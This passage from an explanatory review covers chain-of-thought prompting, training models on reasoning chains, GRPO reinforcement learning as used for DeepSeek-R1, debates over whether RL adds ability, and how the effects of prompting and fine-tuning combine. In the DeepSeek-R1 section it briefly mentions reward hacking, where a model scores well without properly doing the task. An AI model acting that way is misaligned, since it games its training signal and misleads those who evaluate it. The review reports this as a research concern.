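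| Fine-tuning on up to 64 or 8 chains per question | 53.3 | – | 83.8 | – |
| The teacher, with the instruction | 78.9 | 40.3 | 73.9 | 61.8 |

In the fifth row, the maximum was 64 chains for MultiArith and 8 for dates. Training on chains greatly improved results on simple arithmetic and dates, where the student scored higher than its teacher. On GSM8K it was barely better than training on answers alone, and on CommonsenseQA it was worse. The CommonsenseQA result fits the later finding by Sprague and colleagues that written steps help mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

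Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, reported a larger gain on GSM8K with a larger student, Google's T5 XXL (11 billion weights). Its accuracy rose from 8.11 to 21.99 per cent after training on chains from the largest PaLM. They showed PaLM the correct answer before asking for each chain, which raised the proportion of usable chains from 60 to 79 per cent. The paper's text describes the 8.11 per cent baseline as a model fine-tuned on bare answers, but a table caption describes it as a model without fine-tuning. The text is probably right, because the same table lists 6,725 training examples for the baseline. If so, the gain came from the chains and not just from the extra training.

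Who had written the chains mattered much less. T5 XXL scored 19.94 per cent on GSM8K after training on the dataset's human-written solutions, and 21.99 per cent after training on model-written chains. An external calculator raised the second score to 38.21 per cent, which shows that the model was still making many arithmetic errors. Even with the calculator, it remained well behind the largest PaLM model prompted with worked examples.

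A model fine-tuned on worked reasoning for one task might learn only that task's routine. To test whether such training can have a broader effect, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, used OpenAI's Codex to write 1.84 million chains of thought for 1,060 tasks. They trained two sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned T5, on these chains and tested them on 27 datasets outside the training data. The training raised average accuracy when the models wrote out their steps, from 34.1 to 38.4 per cent for the version with 3 billion weights and from 38.6 to 42.2 per cent for the one with 11 billion.

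Training on chains therefore helped slightly on unfamiliar tasks. The larger model also improved when it answered directly, from 41.0 to 42.6 per cent, so even after training on 1.84 million chains it did no better with written steps than without them.

### Rewarding answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no target chains, so it needs another way to decide which outputs to make more probable. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes one, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers and a program gives each one a reward r_i. The method then converts the rewards into advantages, which compare each answer with the others in its group:

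A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model answers the cafeteria problem four times and gets 9, 27, 29 and 6. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give these values:

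| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

A single success among failures counts three times as much as one of three successes. When all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero (programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), so the model learns nothing from the reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often on the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers will have no successes 85 per cent of the time.

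GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Training maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

minus the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. The clip function holds ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good answer has become more probable by the factor 1 + ε, raising its probability further earns nothing.

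Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a chain contains a mistake but still ends correctly, training reinforces the mistake too. Useful steps still become more probable overall because they appear more often in successful chains.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way, starting from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. After 8,200 steps DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Majority voting raised the final model's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

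DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. It used fixed rules instead, but these didn't make the chains easy to read, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain.

To produce the more usable R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, a reward that slightly reduced performance. After that, it ran supervised training on selected outputs and other material such as writing tasks, followed by a second round of reinforcement learning. Because R1 combines both kinds of fine-tuning, R1-Zero is the cleaner test of reinforcement learning alone.

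*DeepSeek-R1* describes checking and backtracking as strategies that R1-Zero developed by itself. But R1-Zero's rise in accuracy doesn't show whether these strategies were new, because the base model might already have been able to solve most of the problems, though only occasionally.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

Researchers often try to settle this with pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0 per cent. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can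 solve only A.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 32 billion weights. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions easier to sample, and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

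A high pass@k may also reflect lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Six problems are not many, but the base models also caught up in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

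However, pass@k shows only that a model has some chance of producing a correct answer. With enough attempts, even random text would solve any problem. A base model that succeeds once in 256 tries is of little use unless something can pick out the right answer. The results therefore support a claim about where the solutions come from, but they don't show that a base model is as capable in practice as a fine-tuned one.

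*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct test on a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong with greedy decoding. The model without this training also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, GSM8K is easy by current standards, and greedy decoding gives a model only one attempt at each problem.

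Limits on answer length complicate the comparison, because a model may be able to solve a problem but run out of tokens before it finishes. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning to the reasoning models they started from. When the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change in score came from how often the trained model finished in time. When the starting model had enough tokens, the trained model mainly got more of its finished answers right.

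Yang counted a problem as newly solvable only if the starting model had finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Newly solvable problems, minus those that only the starting model could solve, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight attempts can easily miss a rare success, so Yang also checked 144 physics successes that had seemed unique to the trained models. Only five remained after more sampling and closer reading.

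### Recovering the gain without retraining

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing solutions, the original weights should be able to produce similar results. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They raised the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With α = 4, three chains with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. No program can list every possible output, so their method approximates this sharper distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. They reported single-attempt accuracy similar to that of reinforcement learning, and sometimes higher.

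This method of sharpening the base model's own preferences is slow, although Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made it up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewriting where the model was least certain. Its weakness on harder problems is more serious. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that it did no better than greedy decoding on 120 AIME problems with the base version of Qwen3-4B. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models. The method can improve a base model's answers, but it did not replace training in these tests.

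Zhang and colleagues then combined the two versions of Qwen3-4B. The base model generated the text, except that the program used the trained model's choice wherever their most probable next tokens differed. Only about 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3.

Part of the gain came from starting with "Alright", as the trained model usually did. Making the base model do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write it at fixed points lowered accuracy to 4.5 per cent. The trained model had apparently learned where a check was useful, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

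Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activity as it generates text. They found vectors that made base models do things such as check a result or set a subgoal, and used a reasoning model to determine when to apply each one. This closed about 76 per cent of the gap between base models and models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. It closed just 11 per cent of the gap between base models and models fine-tuned on a teacher's chains of thought.

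The difference suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, and that training on a teacher's chains can teach it new ones. But the four models trained by reinforcement learning all came from one project, and the four trained on a teacher's chains all came from DeepSeek, so other differences in training may have contributed. The base models also relied on a trained model to choose when to use an operation, which is itself part of reasoning well.

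Other steering experiments found parts of the skill in the base model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single vector, with the rest of the network unchanged, can recover much of the gain from full fine-tuning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, computed from a base model's activity, that made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model. Fine-tuning had connected an existing internal pattern to a new behaviour, so the ability was partly old and partly new.

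### Evidence that training creates new ability

The clearest evidence comes from supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The fine-tuned version stayed well ahead as the number of attempts per problem grew, so fine-tuning had done more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

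Very small training sets make the effect of fine-tuning harder to interpret. In 2025 two projects, s1 and LIMO, fine-tuned models with 32 billion weights on about a thousand carefully chosen worked solutions, and both models did well in competition mathematics. A thousand solutions can't contain most of the mathematics such a model uses, so much of it must have come from earlier training. But the solutions can still teach a new way of working, such as trying a second method after the first one fails, particularly when stronger reasoning models wrote many of them. Good results from a small training set therefore don't, on their own, show that fine-tuning only brought out abilities the model already had.

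In 2025, the developers of ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that it had widened the range of problems their model could solve. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics at the token limit used in its training, and found that the whole gain came from finishing more answers within that limit. This result depends on a strict definition of a newly solvable problem, which excludes problems that the starting model never got right and on which it sometimes ran out of tokens. If Yang had also counted those, ProRL v2 would have gained 6.7 points in newly solvable problems.

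Cai and colleagues found a larger effect by dealing with groups in which every answer is wrong. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256. The model trained on a teacher model's solutions to these problems, then went through a round of GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

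This is strong evidence that a training programme can extend what a model can solve, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a teacher's reasoning chains can widen the range of problems a model is able to solve.

Zhang and colleagues' combined model suggests that pass@k can also understate how useful a trained model's choices are. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4 per cent and the combination 67.5 per cent. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could have been due to chance. The trained model's choices may be more useful in the combination because the base model still contributes a wider variety of approaches.

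*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new ability by combining simpler skills. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It completes the chain about six times in a million, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 90 per cent per step, the model completes the chain 35 per cent of the time. In practice, it can now solve a problem it couldn't before, although it could already do each step some of the time.

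Zelikman and colleagues had seen something similar in arithmetic. Without hints, GPT-J generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter. When skills build on one another like this, training a model to perform the simpler ones reliably is a way to teach it the harder ones. The pass@k results depend heavily on whether the training problems cover the intermediate skills.

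## What does it mean to call the two interventions orthogonal?

Chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning can both make a model more likely to write sound steps, and one might call them orthogonal if they do so independently. In geometry, two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so moving along one leaves your position along the other unchanged. Here, the word could mean that anyone can set the prompt and the weights separately, that the gains from the two add up, or that it makes no difference which comes first. The first is true by construction, but only experiments can show whether the other two are true.

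### Separate control

Any prompt that fits in a model's context window can be used with any version of its weights. This includes prompts that make the answers worse, so we can't infer anything about accuracy from this compatibility.

In their original paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues used the word "orthogonal" to contrast the question side of the text with the answer side, not prompting with fine-tuning. Other researchers had been improving the input part of the prompt, for example by putting instructions before the question. Wei and colleagues described their own work as "the orthogonal direction of augmenting the outputs" with a chain of thought. In the notation used here, instructions and worked exemplars both belong to x. Wei and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so their experiments can't show whether the gains from prompting and fine-tuning add up.

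### Does the order matter?

Given a prompt x′ and weights θ′, the model computes p_θ′(y | x′) regardless of which was chosen first. The order matters only when one choice depends on the other, as it can with prompt optimisation, an automatic search for the instructions or exemplars that score best. A search before fine-tuning finds a prompt that suits the original weights, and training then adapts the weights to that prompt. A search after fine-tuning finds a prompt that suits the new weights. The two orders can therefore produce different prompts and different weights. On a fact-checking task, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, found that optimising the prompt and then training did no better than training alone, but optimising the prompt after training helped.

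Order can matter a great deal when both interventions change the weights. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, measured order sensitivity as the absolute difference between two scores:

|S(A, then B) − S(B, then A)|

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of methods for editing facts in a model, compressing it and removing unwanted knowledge. In one case, they fine-tuned a model on new facts and also compressed it by setting some of its weights to zero. Compressing the model after fine-tuning destroyed the new facts much faster than compressing it first. Their measure of how much order matters would also work for a prompt search and a training run, but they studied only changes to the weights, so their results don't show how much order matters for prompting.

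### Do the effects add up?

Answering this takes four scores: one with neither intervention, one with each alone and one with both. Medical researchers use the same two-by-two design to test two treatments in one trial. The interaction, I, is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define it for the response rates of patients, and the same formula works for a model's score S:

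I = S(both) − S(prompt only) − S(weights only) + S(neither)

Suppose a model scores 20 per cent with neither intervention, 35 with a better prompt, 45 with fine-tuning and 50 with both. The prompt alone adds 15 points and fine-tuning alone adds 25, so if the effects were additive, the score with both would be 60. The interaction is therefore 50 − 60 = −10 points. The better prompt adds 15 points with the original weights but only 5 with the fine-tuned ones. A negative interaction means that the gains overlap, but combining the interventions can still help, as it does here, where using both gives the highest score.

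Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, measured all four scores for Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral AI with 24 billion weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 26,000 examples of molecular properties and chemical reactions. They tested the original and fine-tuned models with a minimal prompt and with a better one that included a request for step-by-step reasoning, a fixed output format, chemical rules and warnings about common mistakes. Their experiment therefore concerns prompting in general, not just chain-of-thought prompting.

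They scored how often the model followed the required format, how often its molecules were chemically possible, and how often its plans for making a molecule were feasible. The first four columns of figures show their results in per cent. The last two show what the combination would score if the two effects added in percentage points or in log-odds.

| Measure | Neither | Better prompt | Fine-tuning | Both | Both, if points add | Both, if log-odds add |
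|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 12.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 96.3 | 110.2 | 94.8 |
| Valid molecules | 15.7 | 50.6 | 72.1 | 97.4 | 107.0 | 93.4 |
| Feasible plans | 8.4 | 26.6 | 51.2 | 74.4 | 69.4 | 80.6 |

In percentage points, the interaction for valid molecules is 97.4 − 50.6 − 72.1 + 15.7 = −9.6. The paper's text sometimes gives 50.3 instead of 50.6, which would change the result only to −9.3. Malikussaid and Nuha concluded that prompting and fine-tuning showed "diminishing returns rather than true synergy".

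However, the interaction had to be negative. The better prompt added 34.9 points to the original model's score, but the fine-tuned model was only 27.9 points below 100 per cent. Even a perfect score with both interventions would have given an interaction of −7.0. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the ceiling on the score, so it is weak evidence about whether the two interventions do the same job.

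### Why the answer depends on the scale

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, has no ceiling. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. With neither intervention, the odds of a valid molecule were 15.7 to 84.3, or 0.186. The better prompt multiplied them by 5.5, and fine-tuning multiplied them by 13.9. Together, these factors would give odds of about 14.2, or a probability of 93.4 per cent. The actual result was 97.4 per cent, or odds of 37.5. The interaction is therefore positive on this scale, because the combination did better than expected from the separate effects.

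The share of invalid molecules shows the same thing without logarithms. Fine-tuning cut it from 84.3 to 27.9 per cent with the minimal prompt, a factor of 3, and from 49.4 to 2.6 per cent with the better prompt, a factor of 19. The combination therefore shows diminishing returns if we measure the increase in valid molecules, but synergy if we measure the factor by which invalid ones fell.

For feasible plans, the pattern is reversed. The combination scored 5.0 points higher than adding the separate effects in percentage points predicts, but lower than adding them in log-odds predicts. Not all three measures therefore show diminishing returns in percentage points, although the feasibility result is too imprecise to be conclusive. It is based on 250 tasks, and if the four scores vary independently, an interaction of 5 points is about the size of its standard error.

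Conflicts of this kind are a general feature of interactions. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, explains that converting probabilities to an unbounded scale can create an interaction or remove one. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other when measured in differences, in ratios or in both. The algebra is short. Let N, P, W and B be the scores with neither intervention, the prompt, the new weights and both. No interaction in differences means B = P + W − N, and no interaction in ratios means B = P × W / N. Both equations can hold only if

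(P − N) × (W − N) = 0

which means that the prompt or the fine-tuning had no effect on its own. So if both interventions work, "their effects are independent" is an incomplete claim until someone names the scale.

Percentage points suit a user who wants to know how many more correct answers a second intervention will bring. Log-odds are closer to how a model produces probabilities. If a prompt and a training run each raised the score of a correct output by a fixed amount, as in the simplified update described earlier, their effects would add in log-odds.

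But a benchmark result is an average over many problems, and averaging can hide additive effects. Suppose the model never solves half the problems, even with both interventions. On the other half, each intervention multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, so accuracy is 10 per cent with neither, 50 with either alone and 90 with both. Accuracy on the whole benchmark is then 5, 25 and 45 per cent. If the effects were additive in log-odds on the whole benchmark, accuracy with both would be 68 per cent. The interaction therefore looks negative, even though the effects add up exactly on every problem the model can solve.

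Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If each intervention helps by itself but the combination scores no higher than the better of the two, their effects don't add up on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), for example, accuracy rose from 40.8 per cent to 59.0 with a step-by-step instruction and to 59.1 with a change to the weights, but was 58.4 with both.

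### When the weights change along with the prompt

The formula assumes that both fine-tuned cells use the same weights. In many experiments, they don't. Researchers fine-tune a model with the old prompt for one cell, then start again from the original weights and fine-tune it with the new prompt for the other, so that each model is used with the prompt it was trained on. The two cells then have different weights, because the training prompt affects the result. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a study in which adapting a model to one prompt made it perform worse with other wordings.

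In the invented scores from before, the model gets 20 per cent with neither intervention, 35 with the better prompt, 45 with fine-tuning and 50 with both. The 50 comes from fine-tuning the model with the old prompt and then testing it with the better one. A model fine-tuned with the better prompt might instead score 62.

| Weights in the "both" cell | Score with both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
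| Trained with the old prompt | 50 | 50 − 35 − 45 + 20 = −10 |
| Trained with the new prompt | 62 | 62 − 35 − 45 + 20 = +2 |

The extra 12 points come from retraining. The second row helps someone choose between complete training recipes, but it doesn't show how the better prompt affects a given fine-tuned model.

Keeping the weights fixed still leaves a difficulty, because the weights were trained with one of the prompts. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model while repeatedly improving its prompts. Tested with the original prompt, the model scored 11.6 per cent on the fact-checking task, compared with 16.4 per cent for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. "Fine-tuning only" can therefore look weak simply because the test uses a prompt the weights were not trained for.

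### What a fair test needs

In a strict test, researchers run the same two sets of weights with the same two prompts. To measure the effect of retraining as well, they can use three sets: the original weights, weights trained with the old prompt and weights trained with the new prompt. Testing each set with both prompts gives six scores. Malikussaid and Nuha met the basic requirement by running one fine-tuned model with both prompts.

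Researchers should also choose the scale before they see the results. Otherwise, they could report the figures for valid molecules as either synergy or diminishing returns. If they publish all four scores, readers can calculate the interaction on another scale.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single effect, because it combines the random error of four scores instead of two. Walter and Belo note that factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions. With n problems per cell, independent results and accuracies near 50 per cent, the standard error of the interaction is about 1/√n. For 1,000 problems per cell, roughly the size of the GSM8K test set, the 95 per cent margin is about ±6 percentage points. Reducing it to ±2 points would take about 9,600 problems per cell. In experiments on models, unlike in drug trials, every problem can go into all four cells,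 which usually narrows the margin.

More problems don't reduce the variation between training runs, so a fair test also needs several runs with different random seeds, which set things like the order of the training data. The confidence intervals that Malikussaid and Nuha report cover differences between tasks but not between training runs. Prompting tests also need repeating, because the order of the exemplars can affect accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering them could move GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent. They averaged their own LaMDA results over five random orders and found that the order made little difference to chain-of-thought prompting.

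Finally, the problems must be hard enough to leave room for both gains. If the prompt adds 30 points and fine-tuning adds 40, a model that starts at 50 per cent cannot show an additive effect in percentage points, because the total would be 120 per cent. Log-odds have no ceiling, but near 100 per cent a few extra failures change them a lot. If the 97.4 per cent for valid molecules means 13 failures in 500, five more failures would cut the odds from 37.5 to 26.8. Scores in the middle of the range are easier to interpret. For example, if a model scores 20 per cent with neither intervention, 40 with one, 60 with the other and 80 with both, the interaction is zero in both percentage points and log-odds.

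## Do prompting and fine-tuning do more together than either alone?

Combining prompting with fine-tuning usually gives a higher score than either alone, but the combined gain is often smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on automatic prompt optimisation, in which even the unoptimised prompts generally ask for step-by-step reasoning. These experiments therefore test whether a better prompt adds to fine-tuning, not whether asking for a chain of thought does.

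### One score, two things to change

Let q be a question and z the part of the prompt that stays the same for every question, such as the instructions and exemplars. The full prompt x is z followed by q. Prompt optimisation and fine-tuning both aim to raise the same average reward:

J(θ, z) = average of r(q, y), over questions q and outputs y drawn from p_θ(y | z, q)

As before, r is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fine-tuning changes θ, prompt optimisation changes z, and joint optimisation changes both to find the pair with the highest J.

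Improving the prompt and the weights in a single step is hard. Training can adjust the weights slightly in whichever direction raises the reward because they are numbers, but a prompt is text, so a program has to propose new versions and test them. Researchers therefore usually alternate between improving the prompt with the weights fixed and training the weights with the prompt fixed.

Alternating between prompt search and fine-tuning can help because a better prompt produces more correct reasoning chains to train on. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1-Zero, gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. With eight attempts per group, raising the success rate on a hard problem from 2 to 20 per cent cuts the share of all-failure groups from 85 to 17 per cent. After training, a second prompt search can fit the prompt to the new weights.

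But alternating can get stuck. In this invented example, each number is a score in per cent:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 | 35 |
| New weights | 38 | 60 |

Changing only the prompt or only the weights lowers the score from 40, so a procedure that accepts only improvements never reaches 60. Making smaller changes to each can sometimes avoid this, which is one reason to switch between them often.

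### BetterTogether

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tested this kind of alternation, which they called BetterTogether, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The tasks were GSM8K; HotPotQA, where the model has to find two Wikipedia articles to answer a question; and Iris, where it identifies a flower's species from four measurements. The scores are historical, since all three models are older than today's reasoning models.

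Both steps used the model's own outputs that led to correct answers. To optimise the prompt, a program collected these outputs by running the model on training questions, tried six selections of them as exemplars and chose the selection that scored best on other questions. To change the weights, Soylu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such outputs with LoRA, much as in STaR.

These are the results for Mistral, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

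| Strategy | HotPotQA | GSM8K | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.2 | 40.3 | 26.0 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 46.4 | 57.3 |
| Weights only | 22.9 | 40.7 | 29.3 |
| Prompt, then weights | 36.3 | 47.3 | 30.7 |
| Weights, then prompt | 33.0 | 48.3 | 66.7 |
| Prompt, weights, prompt | 37.6 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

On GSM8K, nearly all the gain came from the prompt. The two-step combinations scored 0.9 and 1.9 points higher than the prompt alone, but single runs of the better combination varied by 4.1 points, from 46.0 to 50.1 per cent. On Iris, the order of the two steps changed the score by 36 points. The test had only 50 flowers, so each was worth 2 points, but the gap was far larger than the variation between runs.

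A combined strategy scored highest in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, but this count favors the combinations because it takes the best of three. In a stricter comparison, "prompt, weights, prompt" beat two rounds of prompt search with no training in between in only five of the nine pairings. The fine-tuning was light, adapting only some of the matrices in the attention layers, so stronger training might have contributed more.

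Llama 2's results on Iris show most clearly how a better prompt can help training. With the plain prompt, the model got every question wrong, which left Soylu and colleagues with too few correct outputs to train on. Optimised exemplars raised its accuracy to 56.7 per cent, which made training possible.

On Iris, though, training after the prompt search lowered accuracy by 27 to 35 points in all three models. One possible reason is a mismatch between the training and test prompts. Before training, Soylu and colleagues replaced the optimised prompt in each training pair with the plain one. They don't say which prompt they used in the test, but the training step in their algorithm changes only the weights, which implies that the optimised prompt stayed in place. If so, they tested the new weights with exemplars that had not been in the prompt during training.

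In "prompt, then weights", the model learned from chains it had written with the optimised prompt, while the "weights only" model learned from chains written with the plain one, so the two ended up with different weights. In "weights, then prompt", the training was the same as in "weights only", but the search found a different prompt from the one it found for the original model. Subtracting the separate gains from the joint gain gives an interaction of −29.9 points for Mistral on Iris in one order and +6.1 in the other. Both figures compare whole procedures, because either the weights or the prompt in the combined run differs from the one tested alone.

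### Reinforcement learning with an optimised prompt

*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning for the training step. It studied programs that call a model several times with a different prompt for each job, such as writing a search query or summarizing the results. Its method, multi-module GRPO, runs the whole program 12 times on each question and scores the final outputs. It then groups matching calls from different runs, such as the second search query from each run, and gives each call the reward its run earned.

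They first optimised the prompts with MIPROv2, a program that searches over instructions and exemplars together. They then kept those prompts fixed during training and testing, which avoids the possible mismatch in BetterTogether. They chose this order because better prompts give reinforcement learning better attempts to start from.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on three tasks. In Banking77, the model must sort customer messages into 77 types. In PAPILLON, it must get help from an outside model without revealing private details. In HoVer, it must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. The table shows the models' scores, averaged over three runs, with the interaction in percentage points. The standard errors are rough estimates that treat the reported spreads as standard deviations and the four scores as independent.

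| Task and model | Neither | Prompt | Weights | Both | Interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Banking77, Qwen | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| PAPILLON, Llama | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | −5.1 | 4.4 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 | −2.0 | 3.6 |
| HoVer, Llama | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | +4.2 | 2.7 |
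| HoVer, Qwen | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | −8.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 | −1.5 | |

Combining prompting and fine-tuning gave the highest average score, and the highest score outright in four of the six rows. Using both was therefore usually worthwhile, although on average the combined gain was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

On HoVer, the interaction was about +4 points for Llama and −8 for Qwen. The Llama figure could easily be due to variation between runs, but the Qwen figure is much too large for that. The 100 per cent limit on scores doesn't explain it either. Adding the effects in log-odds, which accounts for that limit, predicts 78 per cent, but Qwen scored 71.5. Qwen later reached 75.3 per cent on the same task with a different version of the training, so a higher score was possible.

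The search queries suggest that the gains overlapped because the optimised prompt and training both led the model to search with keywords instead of full sentences, which suited the search engine better. Once one had made this change, the other had less to add. For a claim involving the actors Jessica Stroup and Alex Wise, the model with the plain prompt wrote a full question, which found none of the three articles it needed. With the optimised prompt, it wrote "Alex Wise Iron Fist character" and found two. After training alone, it wrote "Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe" and found all three.

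Prompt search took an average of 1.4 hours on one H100 graphics processor, while training took 18.7 hours on two. Training used about 27 times as much processor time and produced an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 3.7 for prompt search.

### Can a prompt search replace training?

A more effective search might leave less for training to do. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed a prompt search that uses written feedback as well as scores. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

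1. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs the model with it on a few training problems.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the model's reasoning, the scores and any feedback, such as an error message. It then works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores better on the same problems, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA's "Pareto" rule determines which prompts it develops further. It keeps a prompt if no other candidate scores higher on at least one particular problem, unless another prompt makes it redundant. This can preserve a prompt that has a mediocre average but contains the only advice that solves a certain kind of problem. On four tasks, the rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always developed the prompt with the best average.

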